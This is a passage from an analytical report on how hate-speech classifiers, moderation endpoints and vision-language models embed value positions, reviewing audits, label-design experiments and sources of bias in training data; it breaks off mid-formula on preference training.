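Civelli and colleagues found opposite leanings in models given left-wing and right-wing personas. The personas hardly changed the models' accuracy on general hate speech, which went from 80.8% to 81.3% for Qwen2.5-32B. On hateful posts about political groups, the results depended on the target. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 70% of the posts attacking liberals when it had a left-wing persona and 51% when it had a right-wing one. For posts attacking right-wingers, the figures were 63% and 76%. The odds ratio, which is the odds of a flag under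 a left-wing persona divided by the odds under a right-wing one, was 2.19 for posts attacking liberals and 0.54 for posts attacking right-wingers. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

Rankings can hide disagreement too. The experts and crowdworkers in Jha's data often picked different winners, but both sets of labels produced the same ranking of the six chatbots. Jha warns against being reassured by this, and estimates that with ten chatbots, the probability of at least one changing places would be 0.86.

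A researcher should therefore report distances separately for each topic or target, and list the topics in the dated note before collecting any labels.

### What a match with a group means

Saying that the system "sides with group A" makes A sound more united than it is. Thirty per cent of A wouldn't flag the joke, and 35% of B would. In Jha's data, the two experts on an item disagreed half the time.

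Age, sex and ethnicity are also fairly weak guides to how someone will label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted how annotators would label texts for irony, sarcasm and two other properties. One task was to predict the distribution of labels, and the other was to predict each annotator's own label. The winning team found that examples of a person's past labels improved its predictions a lot, while demographic details added almost nothing. Another team got some benefit from nationality and ethnicity. Even the winner got 28.9% of the individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. Leonardelli and colleagues also note that every annotator in the test had appeared in the training data, so no team had to predict the labels of someone new. Together with the results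 on attitudes from Sap and colleagues, this suggests grouping people by what they believe about the question, where possible, and not only by demographics.

Asking a language model to answer as a member of the group is cheaper than recruiting people from it, but can make the model's answers less accurate. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-trained models to answer as a Black annotator, the models' answers moved further from those of Black annotators. On offensiveness, Black annotators' ratings were 0.052 above the general average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080, exaggerating a real difference. Telling the models to answer as a woman also shifted their ratings, even though women's ratings were almost exactly average.

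The samples are also narrow. OpinionQA and *Annotators with Attitudes* cover only the United States, so they cannot show how a model's position compares with those of people elsewhere. In the larger of the two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 85% of the participants were white. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares content-moderation models with annotators from several parts of the world. When profiled on three of its datasets, the models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On a fourth dataset, the closest groups varied from model to model.

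Pooling everyone doesn't solve the problem, because the larger group then sets the standard. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, and tries it on simulated groups of unequal size. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated the pool. When annotators hardly agreed, even a model that answered at random could pass, so the paper recommends using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

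A close match doesn't show where the position came from, since annotators are only one possible source. The opinions in the output of text-davinci-003 and related models resembled those of the kind of people OpenAI had reported hiring to rate answers, but Santurkar and colleagues decline to conclude that those workers were the cause.

A match also doesn't make the position right. A classifier could closely match the annotators who scored high on racist beliefs. One that agreed with the library cataloguers of 1970 about where to file books on gay themes would have had a very high kappa with them. Distances of 0.10 from one group and 0.25 from another don't determine whose judgement a classifier ought to follow.

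## What audits of hate-speech and content moderation found

Researchers have measured value positions most often in content moderation, although few of them use the term "value position". People disagree about what hate speech is, each platform applies one definition to millions of posts, and outsiders can send test sentences to many commercial moderation systems and record the results. Researchers call a systematic test of this kind an audit.

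### Seven systems, the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on identical sentences. Two were moderation endpoints, services from OpenAI and Mistral that return a score and a yes-or-no label for categories such as hate speech. Four were general language models given a prompt: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Sap and colleagues compared with their annotators.

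Each sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and continued with a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most sentences then ended with an incitement, which was weak ("and we can't let them continue unchecked"), strong ("and they need to be purged") or a specific call to action. The groups included Muslims, women and gay people, but also graduate students, anti-vaxxers, Nazis and "stupid people", and some groups appeared under both slurs and neutral names. Every group appeared with every combination of the other parts, so a difference between two groups' scores can't come from the rest of the sentence.

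The paper reports 55 hostile phrases, but its count of 958,500 hateful sentences implies 54. Each phrase produces 2 × 125 × 71 = 17,750 sentences, where 71 is the 70 incitements plus the option of none. The paper's figure of 7,668 sentences per group also implies 54 phrases. This small slip doesn't affect the findings. Positive and neutral sentences, added as a check, brought the total number of sentences to about 1.3 million.

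On the hateful sentences, mean scores ran from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.569 and Mistral Large 0.797, with the other three in between. Scores for particular groups also differed widely. For six of the systems, the means for two of the groups were:

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
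| Mistral's endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

The scores were most consistent for sexual orientation, gender and race, with standard deviations of 0.194, 0.223 and 0.231. They varied most for class (0.296), education (0.311) and interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.311). Part of the difference is a ceiling effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.822, which leaves less room for disagreement than the 0.500 average for interest groups. The largest possible standard deviation is about a quarter lower at the first mean (0.38) than at the second (0.50), but the observed one is more than a third lower, so the ceiling probably doesn't explain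 the whole difference.

One system gives a set of sentences 0.417 and another gives the same set 0.943. Since the sentences are the same, the difference must come from choices people made about data, categories or instructions. A platform that picks one of these systems also accepts its answer. The disagreement doesn't show which answer is right, and neither would a vote among the seven systems, since they could all share a mistake.

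Even when systems agree, their scores can reflect a choice. All six systems in the table scored hostility towards Christians higher than hostility towards "woke people". That fits a common definition of hate speech, which Fasching and Lelkes also use, as disparaging people for protected characteristics such as race or religion. Political outlook is usually not included. Whether it should be is contested, and because these systems lean the same way, comparing them with one another would not reveal that they take a position.

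### Strictness or a position?

The scores mean different things, so the averages don't show that Mistral's endpoint is stricter on hate speech than Perspective. The two endpoints return a level of confidence that a text contains prohibited speech, while the prompt for the four language models asked for a severity rating from 1 to 10, with 5 for "moderate". Fasching and Lelkes apparently rescaled these ratings so that 1 became 0 and 10 became 1. If so, GPT-4o's 0.569 is a rating of about 6.

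Perspective scores toxicity, not hate speech. Its maker, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that would probably drive people out of a conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised the score on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't measure severity or how many annotators would object.

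Differences like these are in calibration, meaning what a given score stands for. Suppose system A scores three posts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and system B scores them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A's average is twice B's, but if A's operator removes everything above 0.5 and B's removes everything above 0.2, both remove the same two posts.

Recalibrating a classifier can stretch or compress its scores, but it doesn't change the order in which it ranks posts. If two classifiers rank the same posts in opposite orders, that is therefore much better evidence that their values differ than a gap between their average scores. The table shows no such reversal. Changing "woke people" to "Christians" shifts the scores of OpenAI's endpoint far more than those of GPT-4o, but the endpoint's scores are also more spread out in general, so the larger shift doesn't prove that it gives more weight to religion.

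Claude and OpenAI's moderation endpoint ranked friendly sentences containing racial slurs and hostile sentences about woke people in opposite orders. Fasching and Lelkes put slurs into sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people". Claude scored those with racial slurs, especially anti-Black ones, between 0.855 and 0.998, compared with 0.538 for the hostile sentences. The endpoint scored them between 0.018 and 0.142, compared with 0.417 for the hostile sentences. Stretching either system's scale would not remove this difference, because it would not change the order of the scores. The two systems differ on whether a slur makes a sentence hateful regardless of what else it says, and people disagree about this too.

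Civelli and colleagues' experiment with political personas passes the same test. Changing the persona raised the flag rate for one political side and lowered it for the other, whereas a stricter threshold would have raised both.

Some of the study's "false positives" are also debatable. Mistral's endpoint scored friendly sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan and white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 and 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes treat the high scores as mistakes about benign text, but many people would say that praising the Klan is hateful, so Fasching and Lelkes are taking a side. The "false positive" label is easier to defend for Perspective's average of 0.596 on friendly sentences about "stupid people", which looks like a reaction to the word "stupid".

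### Where a score becomes a flag

Six of the systems returned a yes-or-no label as well as a score, while Perspective returned only scores. For each of the six systems and each group, Fasching and Lelkes fitted a curve to find the score at which a flag was as likely as no flag.

Each of the two endpoints had the same tipping point for every group, about 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.629 for Mistral's. The language models' tipping points varied with the group or slur. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for Christians and woke people, about 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs, though the slur figure is doubtful because the model often refused to rate sentences containing slurs. The tipping points for Claude and GPT-4o fell to almost zero for the worst slurs because the models flagged nearly every sentence that contained one.

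Even a single language model can give hostility towards two groups the same severity rating but flag only one of them. An auditor who collected only the ratings would miss this. Fasching and Lelkes point out that even with a fixed threshold, which looks fairer, unequal treatment can still enter through the scores. OpenAI's endpoint applied a threshold of 0.40 to every group, and its average score for hostility towards woke people was barely above that.

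Prompt wording probably does not explain why the models disagree. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, ten times each, and every model's classifications were consistent across prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9. The classification results in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* were less consistent, perhaps because few of Fasching and Lelkes's sentences are subtle.

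The study's main weakness is that its test sentences are crude. Real hate speech is often indirect, and few people write sentences like the test example claiming that all graduate students are diluting our heritage. The models are also old now, so the specific scores are out of date. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems' output with people's judgements, which would show whose views each system's output most closely matches.

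### The end of Perspective API

Perspective, one of the seven systems, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Perspective had been free since 2017 and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* lists 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training text. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A platform that kept the same threshold would have become more lenient without anyone there choosing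 this. After the shutdown nobody can rerun such comparisons, although Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts.

Many platforms are replacing tools like this with prompted classifiers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) repeats a warning that the values expressed by one dominant model could shape moderation worldwide. The decisions of the seven systems above differed too much to fit that description, but a platform that switches from one system to another may change how it moderates considerably, even if its written rules stay the same.

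### Reclaimed slurs

Some members of a group targeted by a slur use it among themselves as a sign of pride or affection. Linguists call this reclaiming. The same word from an outsider may be abuse, and members of the group often disagree about whether anyone should use it.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) tested how well models recognise reclaimed slurs, using 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women). It covered four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four built for moderation (OpenAI's endpoint, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as a baseline. Chance and Chang checked whether each system treated a slur as reclaimed or derogatory, and compared this with the majority vote of annotators from the group the slur targets.

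Cohen's kappa was between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the n-word, kappa was negative for nearly every system and highest for Llama 3, at 0.04. Annotators had called about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's endpoint were right more often, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of the two labels to the prompt. On the whole, systems built for moderation did no better than general ones.

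WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Some people in these communities would support that, because they don't want to see the words from anybody. But WildGuard is designed to judge whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, and these posts weren't requests. Chance and Chang counted its "harmful" label as "derogatory", which they acknowledge is a rough translation. The 100% rate may therefore reflect the unfamiliar input more than a position on reclaiming.

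The majority vote is also an unreliable standard. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the labels from 21 people recruited through networks for Black, queer and women researchers in AI. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Only the b-word reaches the minimum of 0.2 that *AltRA-Test* recommends. When annotators from the community agree this little, a low kappa doesn't show that a system has misread the community, because the community has no single reading. The systems also did worst on the n-word, which the annotators disagreed about most.

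The annotators were also told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, whereas the models' basic prompt didn't mention the author. The longer prompt defined the labels and also told the models to assume that the author was a group member. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from asking the models the same question as the annotators.

A system without information about a post's author has to judge the post as if a particular kind of person had written it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues also asked their annotators whether they would report each post if its author were an insider, and if its author were an outsider. For the n-word and the f-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers about outsiders. Assuming an outsider protects readers from abuse but removes insiders' posts, and assuming an insider does the opposite. The default is therefore a value position,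 and these figures are better evidence of it than the kappas are.

### The same sentence about women

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), a second study from November 2026, controls the wording much more tightly. It uses HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. HateCheck includes 421 templates, 325 of them hateful, that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Wang and Song ran the templates through four inexpensive models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

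All four models did very well on the usual measure, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on hateful and non-hateful sentences. They scored between 0.953 and 0.966 on the full test set. Wang and Song then computed each group's excess error. For each template, they took 1 if the model was wrong about the group and 0 if it was right, then subtracted the model's average error on the same template for the other six groups. They averaged these differences over all the templates. For example, if a model misclassifies the versions of a sentence about women and Muslims but gets the other five right, that template contributes 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83 to the average for women.

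Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or nearly 10%, compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups. That is an excess of 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.4 to 11.2). The excess was 4.4 points in DeepSeek (2.3 to 6.6) and a small 1.6 in GLM. MiniMax's was 0.6, with an interval that included zero, so the study doesn't establish a gap there. These gaps are hard to see in overall accuracy because women are only one of the seven groups.

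The models also had to give a short reason for each label. Hy4 did not label "I have so much disdain for these women" as hate speech, explaining that it showed "strong personal dislike toward a group of women" but was not dehumanizing or violent. It labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a protected group. Hy4 missed only some versions of 30 templates, and its reasons differed in this way for 22 of them, including this one. Wang and Song found the pattern by searching for set phrases, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced the label. Still, a moderator comparing the two explanations would see different standards.

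Some of Hy4's misses may be reasonable, because identical wording can differ in meaning depending on the group named. People say "I can't stand women like you" in private quarrels, so a model may reasonably read it as personal. "I really am just going to murder that woman" is a threat but perhaps not hate speech. Neither point explains why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening". Most of the gap is better described as a social bias than as a value position, because hardly anyone would defend requiring stronger evidence for contempt for women than for contempt for other groups. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as protected, Hy4's excess fell only to 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

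The study's four models expressed a value position most clearly in the errors they all shared. All four misclassified the same 26 sentences, when independent mistakes would have produced about three shared errors. Twenty-four of the 26 sentences were abuse of individuals or of unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these "not hateful" because they don't target a protected group. The models consistently applied a broader definition of hate speech, which many people share, and their answers were scored as mistakes.

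### Warnings about challenged books

*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, August 2026) studied moderation in how chatbots talk about books that people have tried to remove from American schools and libraries. It used 200 such books from the American Library Association's records and 200 others of similar genre and date that weren't on the association's lists. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, answered 17 questions about each book. One question came from a parent whose 14-year-old wanted to read it.

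Warnings such as "mature content" appeared in 44.6% of answers about the challenged books and 33.3% of answers about the others. The gap ranged from 8.4 percentage points for Claude to 15.3 for Gemini. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers (0.07%) were refusals, so a study that counted only refusals would have concluded that the models treated the two sets of books alike.

The gap in warnings could reflect the books' content, so it doesn't by itself establish that the assistant takes a position on them. Yu and colleagues matched the two sets of books on genre and date but not on sexual content. The challenged set includes *Fifty Shades of Grey* and *Lolita*, while the other includes *Pride and Prejudice*. They estimate that about 65% of the challenged books and about 5% of the others have sexual content, so a perfectly accurate assistant would give more warnings about the challenged set. The largest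 gap, 19 points, was on the question of why the book had been challenged, and a natural answer to that question is a list of objections.

Yu and colleagues argue that the models exaggerate, because 87.5% of answers about the challenged books mention sexual content. But so do 44.5% of answers about the other books, nine times the estimated share of those books that contain any. The keyword search probably also counted answers that told a parent the book had nothing explicit in it, so a mention doesn't necessarily mean the model said the book had sexual content.

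Answers about the unchallenged books mentioned violence more often than answers about the challenged books (86% against 76%), but contained fewer warnings. The models may warn parents about sex but treat violence in a classic as history, much as people who challenge books in the United States do. Testing this would require comparing books with similar amounts of sex but different amounts of violence, or the reverse.

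### Do newer models follow context better?

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services, including Perspective and an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that condemned hate, and missed hate expressed in coded language. Defenders of current systems can argue that many such failures belong to older filters, which reacted to individual words, whereas language models use the whole sentence as context.

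Some of the newer results support the defenders. In Fasching and Lelkes's test, friendly sentences without slurs averaged about 0.1 on Perspective and below 0.02 on most of the language models. Perspective also ranked near the bottom in the audit of reclaimed slurs. None of the four main studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better still.

Other results show that reading the whole sentence isn't always enough. A post with a reclaimed slur often doesn't reveal who wrote it, and even a better classifier couldn't recover that from the text alone. A platform could supply the author's history or the surrounding conversation, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give an author's claim to belong to a group.

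Even models that detect the context don't always give it as much weight as a critic would. HateCheck includes 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, and MiniMax flagged 27 of them. Its explanations identified the quotations but still treated repeating the words as objectionable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet likewise gave high scores to slurs in openly friendly sentences, while OpenAI's specialised endpoint gave them low scores. Some people think that a slur does harm even inside a quotation or a compliment, so these labels aren't simply failures of comprehension. Hy4's mistakes about women went the other way, since it excused the hostility by attributing it to a private quarrel that the sentence didn't mention.

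## Tracing a position to its source

An audit can show how many hateful sentences about women Hy4 misses, but not why. The web text it was trained on may treat contempt for women as a private matter, the people who rated its answers may not have penalized such contempt, or the prompt may be incomplete. An operator who wants different decisions needs to know the cause, because rewriting a prompt takes minutes and rebuilding a training collection can take months.

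### Changing one stage at a time

A position can enter a classifier when someone defines the categories, collects the examples or instructs the annotators, or when a user chooses the options it can select from. General models are also trained on web data and then on people's preferences between answers, and either stage can introduce a position. To find out whether a stage contributed, a researcher changes it, keeps everything else fixed and repeats the test. The change in the result should be larger than the difference between two training runs that differ only in their random seed.

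Stages can also interact. In the photo archive, the classifier favoured buildings over tents by 23 percentage points, after the correction for the setting. Suppose the company retrains it with new photographs, with new instructions to annotators, and with both (the results are invented):

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old photographs | 23 points | 17 points |
| New photographs | 15 points | 2 points |

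New photographs remove 8 points of the gap under the old instructions but 15 under the new ones, so how much of the gap came from the photographs depends on which instructions are used. A company that tried each change separately would expect the two together to leave a gap of 9 points, but they leave 2.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to draw similar boundaries whatever their architecture (the design of the network), which makes architecture a less likely source of a position. *ImageNet Suffers from Dichotomous Data Difficulty* classed 46.3% of ImageNet's validation images as "trivial" for the models and 11.3% as "impossible". The differences between models' decisions came only from the other 42.4%. Wrong labels did not explain the impossible images, and people could predict with 81.4% accuracy which images would be trivial or impossible.

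Choosing another architecture would hardly matter for more than half of the images. But disputed images may well be concentrated in the 42.4%, so a researcher should check how much several architectures agree on the actual test photographs before ruling out architecture as a source.

### The list of categories

A classifier can't return a label that isn't on its list. ImageNet's list came from WordNet, so it depends partly on decisions that dictionary makers made for other purposes. As Luccioni and Crawford point out, the competition subset has only three categories of person (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), although 17% of its images contain a face. A classifier trained on it has a label for a groom but none for a bride, so it has to give a photograph of a bride alone some other label, perhaps "gown".

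The ImageNet team later cut the full collection's categories of person from 2,832 to 158. Few developers adopted the new list, so the change didn't provide a useful natural experiment. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 published models and found 24 trained on the 2011 version of the full collection and one on the revised version, even though 20 of the 65 were newer than the revision. That one model also has a different architecture from the others, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the list.

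A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice on the same photographs, once with a separate category for brides and once with their current labels. Any difference in how the two copies classify new wedding pictures would then come from the list of categories.

### The examples, and who picked them

If most of the training photographs of a thing look alike, a classifier may learn that version and miss others. Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, investigated how uniform ImageNet's categories are by building a second ImageNet from captions alone. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and selected an image if its caption contained one of a category's names and closely matched the category's name and definition. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

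Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet. LAIONet's images were more varied than ImageNet's, significantly so in almost two-thirds of the categories. They did not seem harder in themselves, since CLIP's accuracy on the two collections differed by only about 2 points. However, CLIP may have had an advantage on LAIONet because Shirali and Hardt used its text component to choose the images.

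Shirali and Hardt attribute the limited variety of ImageNet's pictures to the workers who looked at each candidate and decided whether to keep it, rather than to the search engines that supplied the candidates. Someone who sees a picture can reject it for looking unusual. Choosing by caption lets in more kinds of picture, because a caption such as "our lobster dinner" gives little information about how the dinner looked.

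Shirali and Hardt tested this explanation with ImageNet-V2, a later recreation of the test set. Its three versions differ in selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted an image. Versions with lower selection frequencies had images more like LAIONet's. Comparing the versions comes close to varying the annotators' strictness while keeping the supply of pictures the same. Shirali and Hardt also used recovered captions for about a third of ImageNet's original images. Some captions fitted other categories better than the image's assigned one, so nobody is likely to have chosen those images by text alone.

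The finding matters for contested questions because ImageNet's majority rule removed pictures that split the vote, as a lobster tail in sauce might. This can leave the category narrower than most individual workers would have made it. Shirali and Hardt didn't test for value positions, though. To do that, a researcher could train one classifier on images chosen by caption and another on equally many chosen by eye, then run both on rival test sets. LAIONet is too uneven for this, since about a fifth of its categories have fewer than 36 images.

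### What the annotators are told

Instructions settle some disputed cases before an annotator sees them. According to research that Luccioni and Crawford cite, ImageNet's workers were told to ignore other objects in a picture when they checked a label. A worker shown a lobster on a plate with a lemon was therefore supposed to confirm "lobster". As a result, many photographs have several defensible labels.

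An experiment on instructions takes fairly little work. The archive could randomly give half its annotators the instruction "tag what the building or vehicle is" and the other half "tag what it is to the people who use it". The assignment must be random because annotators' own beliefs also affect their labels. Both halves would label the same photographs, and the archive would train one classifier on each set of labels. If the two sets hardly differ on the first few hundred photographs, the archive can skip the training.

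### The options offered at use

CLIP users can write a new list of categories at any time, and the model picks the best match. The OpenAI study *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) calls writing this list "class design" and tests how much it matters.

CLIP classified 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by age, gender and race. The options were 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three labels related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces a non-human label. The rate was about 14% for Black people and below 8% for every other group. CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of male faces and 9.8% of female faces.

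People under 20 were the most likely to get either kind of label. Agarwal and colleagues then added one option, "child", and ran the test again. The table gives the share of faces with a non-human or crime-related label:

| Age | Original options | With "child" added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
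| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The fall must come from the list of labels, because nothing else changed. CLIP scores each label against the picture separately, so adding a label doesn't change the other scores. Every face that lost a degrading label therefore went to "child". Among the youngest children in the table, this accounted for 30.7 of the original 35.0 points. The association between these faces and the degrading labels remained in the model, so the old labels would return if a later user deleted "child".

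The same reasoning makes the results by race hard to interpret. White faces got crime-related labels most often (24.9%), followed by Indian (24.4%), Middle Eastern (19.7%) and Black faces (16.4%), while the rate for East Asian faces was 1.3%. To avoid a crime label, a white man's face had to score higher on a label such as "white man". Web captions may seldom mention that somebody is white, which would lower the score for that label. Some of the difference between groups may therefore come from the alternative labels and not from any link with crime. Birhane and colleagues reused OpenAI's seven degrading labels but offered "human being" as the only alternative, so their rates are not directly comparable with these.

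Thresholds had a similar effect. A high threshold hides a model's weaker associations with men and women from users without removing them. Agarwal and colleagues used CLIP to label photographs of members of the US Congress with 300 occupations, accepting every label whose probability exceeded a threshold. At 4.0%, the most probable labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. With a second list of labels, taken from the output of three commercial services, CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men and words for hair more often to women. Lowering the threshold on that list added words such as "suit" and "tie" for men.

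An option's name can influence a model's decision more than its definition does. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) examines models that choose among options with written definitions. When an option's name contradicted its definition, one model's accuracy fell to 13.6%, compared with 80.7% when the names were removed. A model that had never received the names became sensitive to them once the researchers added them. If the archive defines "home" as any place where someone lives, a model of this kind might still leave out tents because of the word "home".

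### Do current models behave like CLIP?

Newer models seem to give degrading labels much less often, but the tests aren't similar enough to CLIP's to show why. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2025) showed 420 adult faces to five open models that answer in words. The models had to choose one of 32 occupations, including "Criminal". Together they chose "Criminal" 8 times, about 0.4% of the time, and 5 times when they also had to give reasons. The choices leaned towards men, and one model cited a turban as its reason. But this list had 31 harmless options and OpenAI's had 14, so the improvement may come partly from the extra options. The study also left out everyone under 20, the group for whom the label "child" made the difference.

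*DataComp* (2023) repeated OpenAI's test on CLIP-style models trained on other data. These models put at most 0.1% of the faces in any group into the non-human categories, so that part of the 2021 result evidently depended on CLIP's training as well as on the categories offered. A study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, however, found that vision-language models were four to seven times as likely to give harmful labels to people with darker skin, and that larger image encoders were more confident in those labels.

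Whether a model can decline to answer matters too. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) audited SteerViT, which takes a picture and a phrase and highlights the part of the picture that fits. Shown four women of different races and the phrase "the man", it picked the Black woman 75.6% of the time, when chance would be 25%. Its output is a softmax over regions of the picture, so the scores always add up to one and it has to highlight some region, even when none fits the phrase. Qwen2.5-VL, which answers in words, replied that there were no men.

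Evidence is mixed on whether letting language models opt out changes their answers. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) removed the answer "Unknown" from questions given to models including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Stereotyping was then strongest on questions about race and social class. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to other tests, and the models' preferences rarely shifted by more than 5 percentage points. Their definite answers followed much the same pattern as before.

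These findings are compatible if an opt-out mainly reduces the number of answers without changing their direction. "Child" worked differently because it was the right answer for many of the pictures. For the archive, adding "campsite" might likewise reduce the number of tents labeled "home", whereas adding "not sure" might have little effect.

### Pretraining on web data

General models pick up associations from words and pictures that occur together on the web. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. In images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole collection, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of Middle Eastern people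 was 206% higher. The shares of white and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether such patterns carry over into models, using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they compared the share of women in the matching images with how strongly CLIP models trained on the collection linked the word to women. A linear fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in one CLIP model, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captioned images showed people who weren't white.

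This is good evidence that web data is a major source of gender associations, but it is still correlational. LAION-400M used OpenAI's CLIP to discard images that didn't match their text, so it may contain some of that older model's associations. A proper test would require rebalancing the captions and training a new model from scratch, which is expensive.

Birhane and colleagues came closer to this by comparing models with the same architecture but different training collections. Whether the larger collection raised or lowered the probability of "criminal" depended on the size of the model. The larger collection also differed in content, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of different data.

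Another approach is to compare many existing models. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, measured associations in 131 CLIP models with 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. They used the same kind of effect size as Steed and Caliskan, then ran a regression to estimate what predicted it. The choice of dataset was the strongest predictor and architecture had very little effect, which fits the ImageNet result. Datasets that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to produce stronger biases. A regression can't fully replace an experiment, since developers who choose the same dataset may also share other habits that the regression leaves out.

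Counting words in the training data can also fail to reveal the source. SteerViT points to Black people more often for crime words than for occupations, by 9.2 percentage points on one set of synthetic faces and 2.6 on real photographs. Yet "criminal" and "thief" never occur in the captions used to train its steering layers, the parts that connect text to image. The ready-made text encoder also didn't place crime words closer to "Black" than occupations were.

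Azizi and colleagues looked for the source by switching off parts of the finished model. Removing the fifth of the six steering layers reduced the 9.2-point difference to 0.5 points. Giving the crime word only to the last two layers and the neutral phrase "the person" to the rest reproduced 93% of the effect. These experiments show where in the model the association takes effect, but not which training examples produced it.

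### Later training on human preferences

Developers often train language models further on people's choices between two answers. They usually first train a reward model, which gives an answer a score r, and then use its scores to train the language model. For each pair of answers, a common penalty is

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))))

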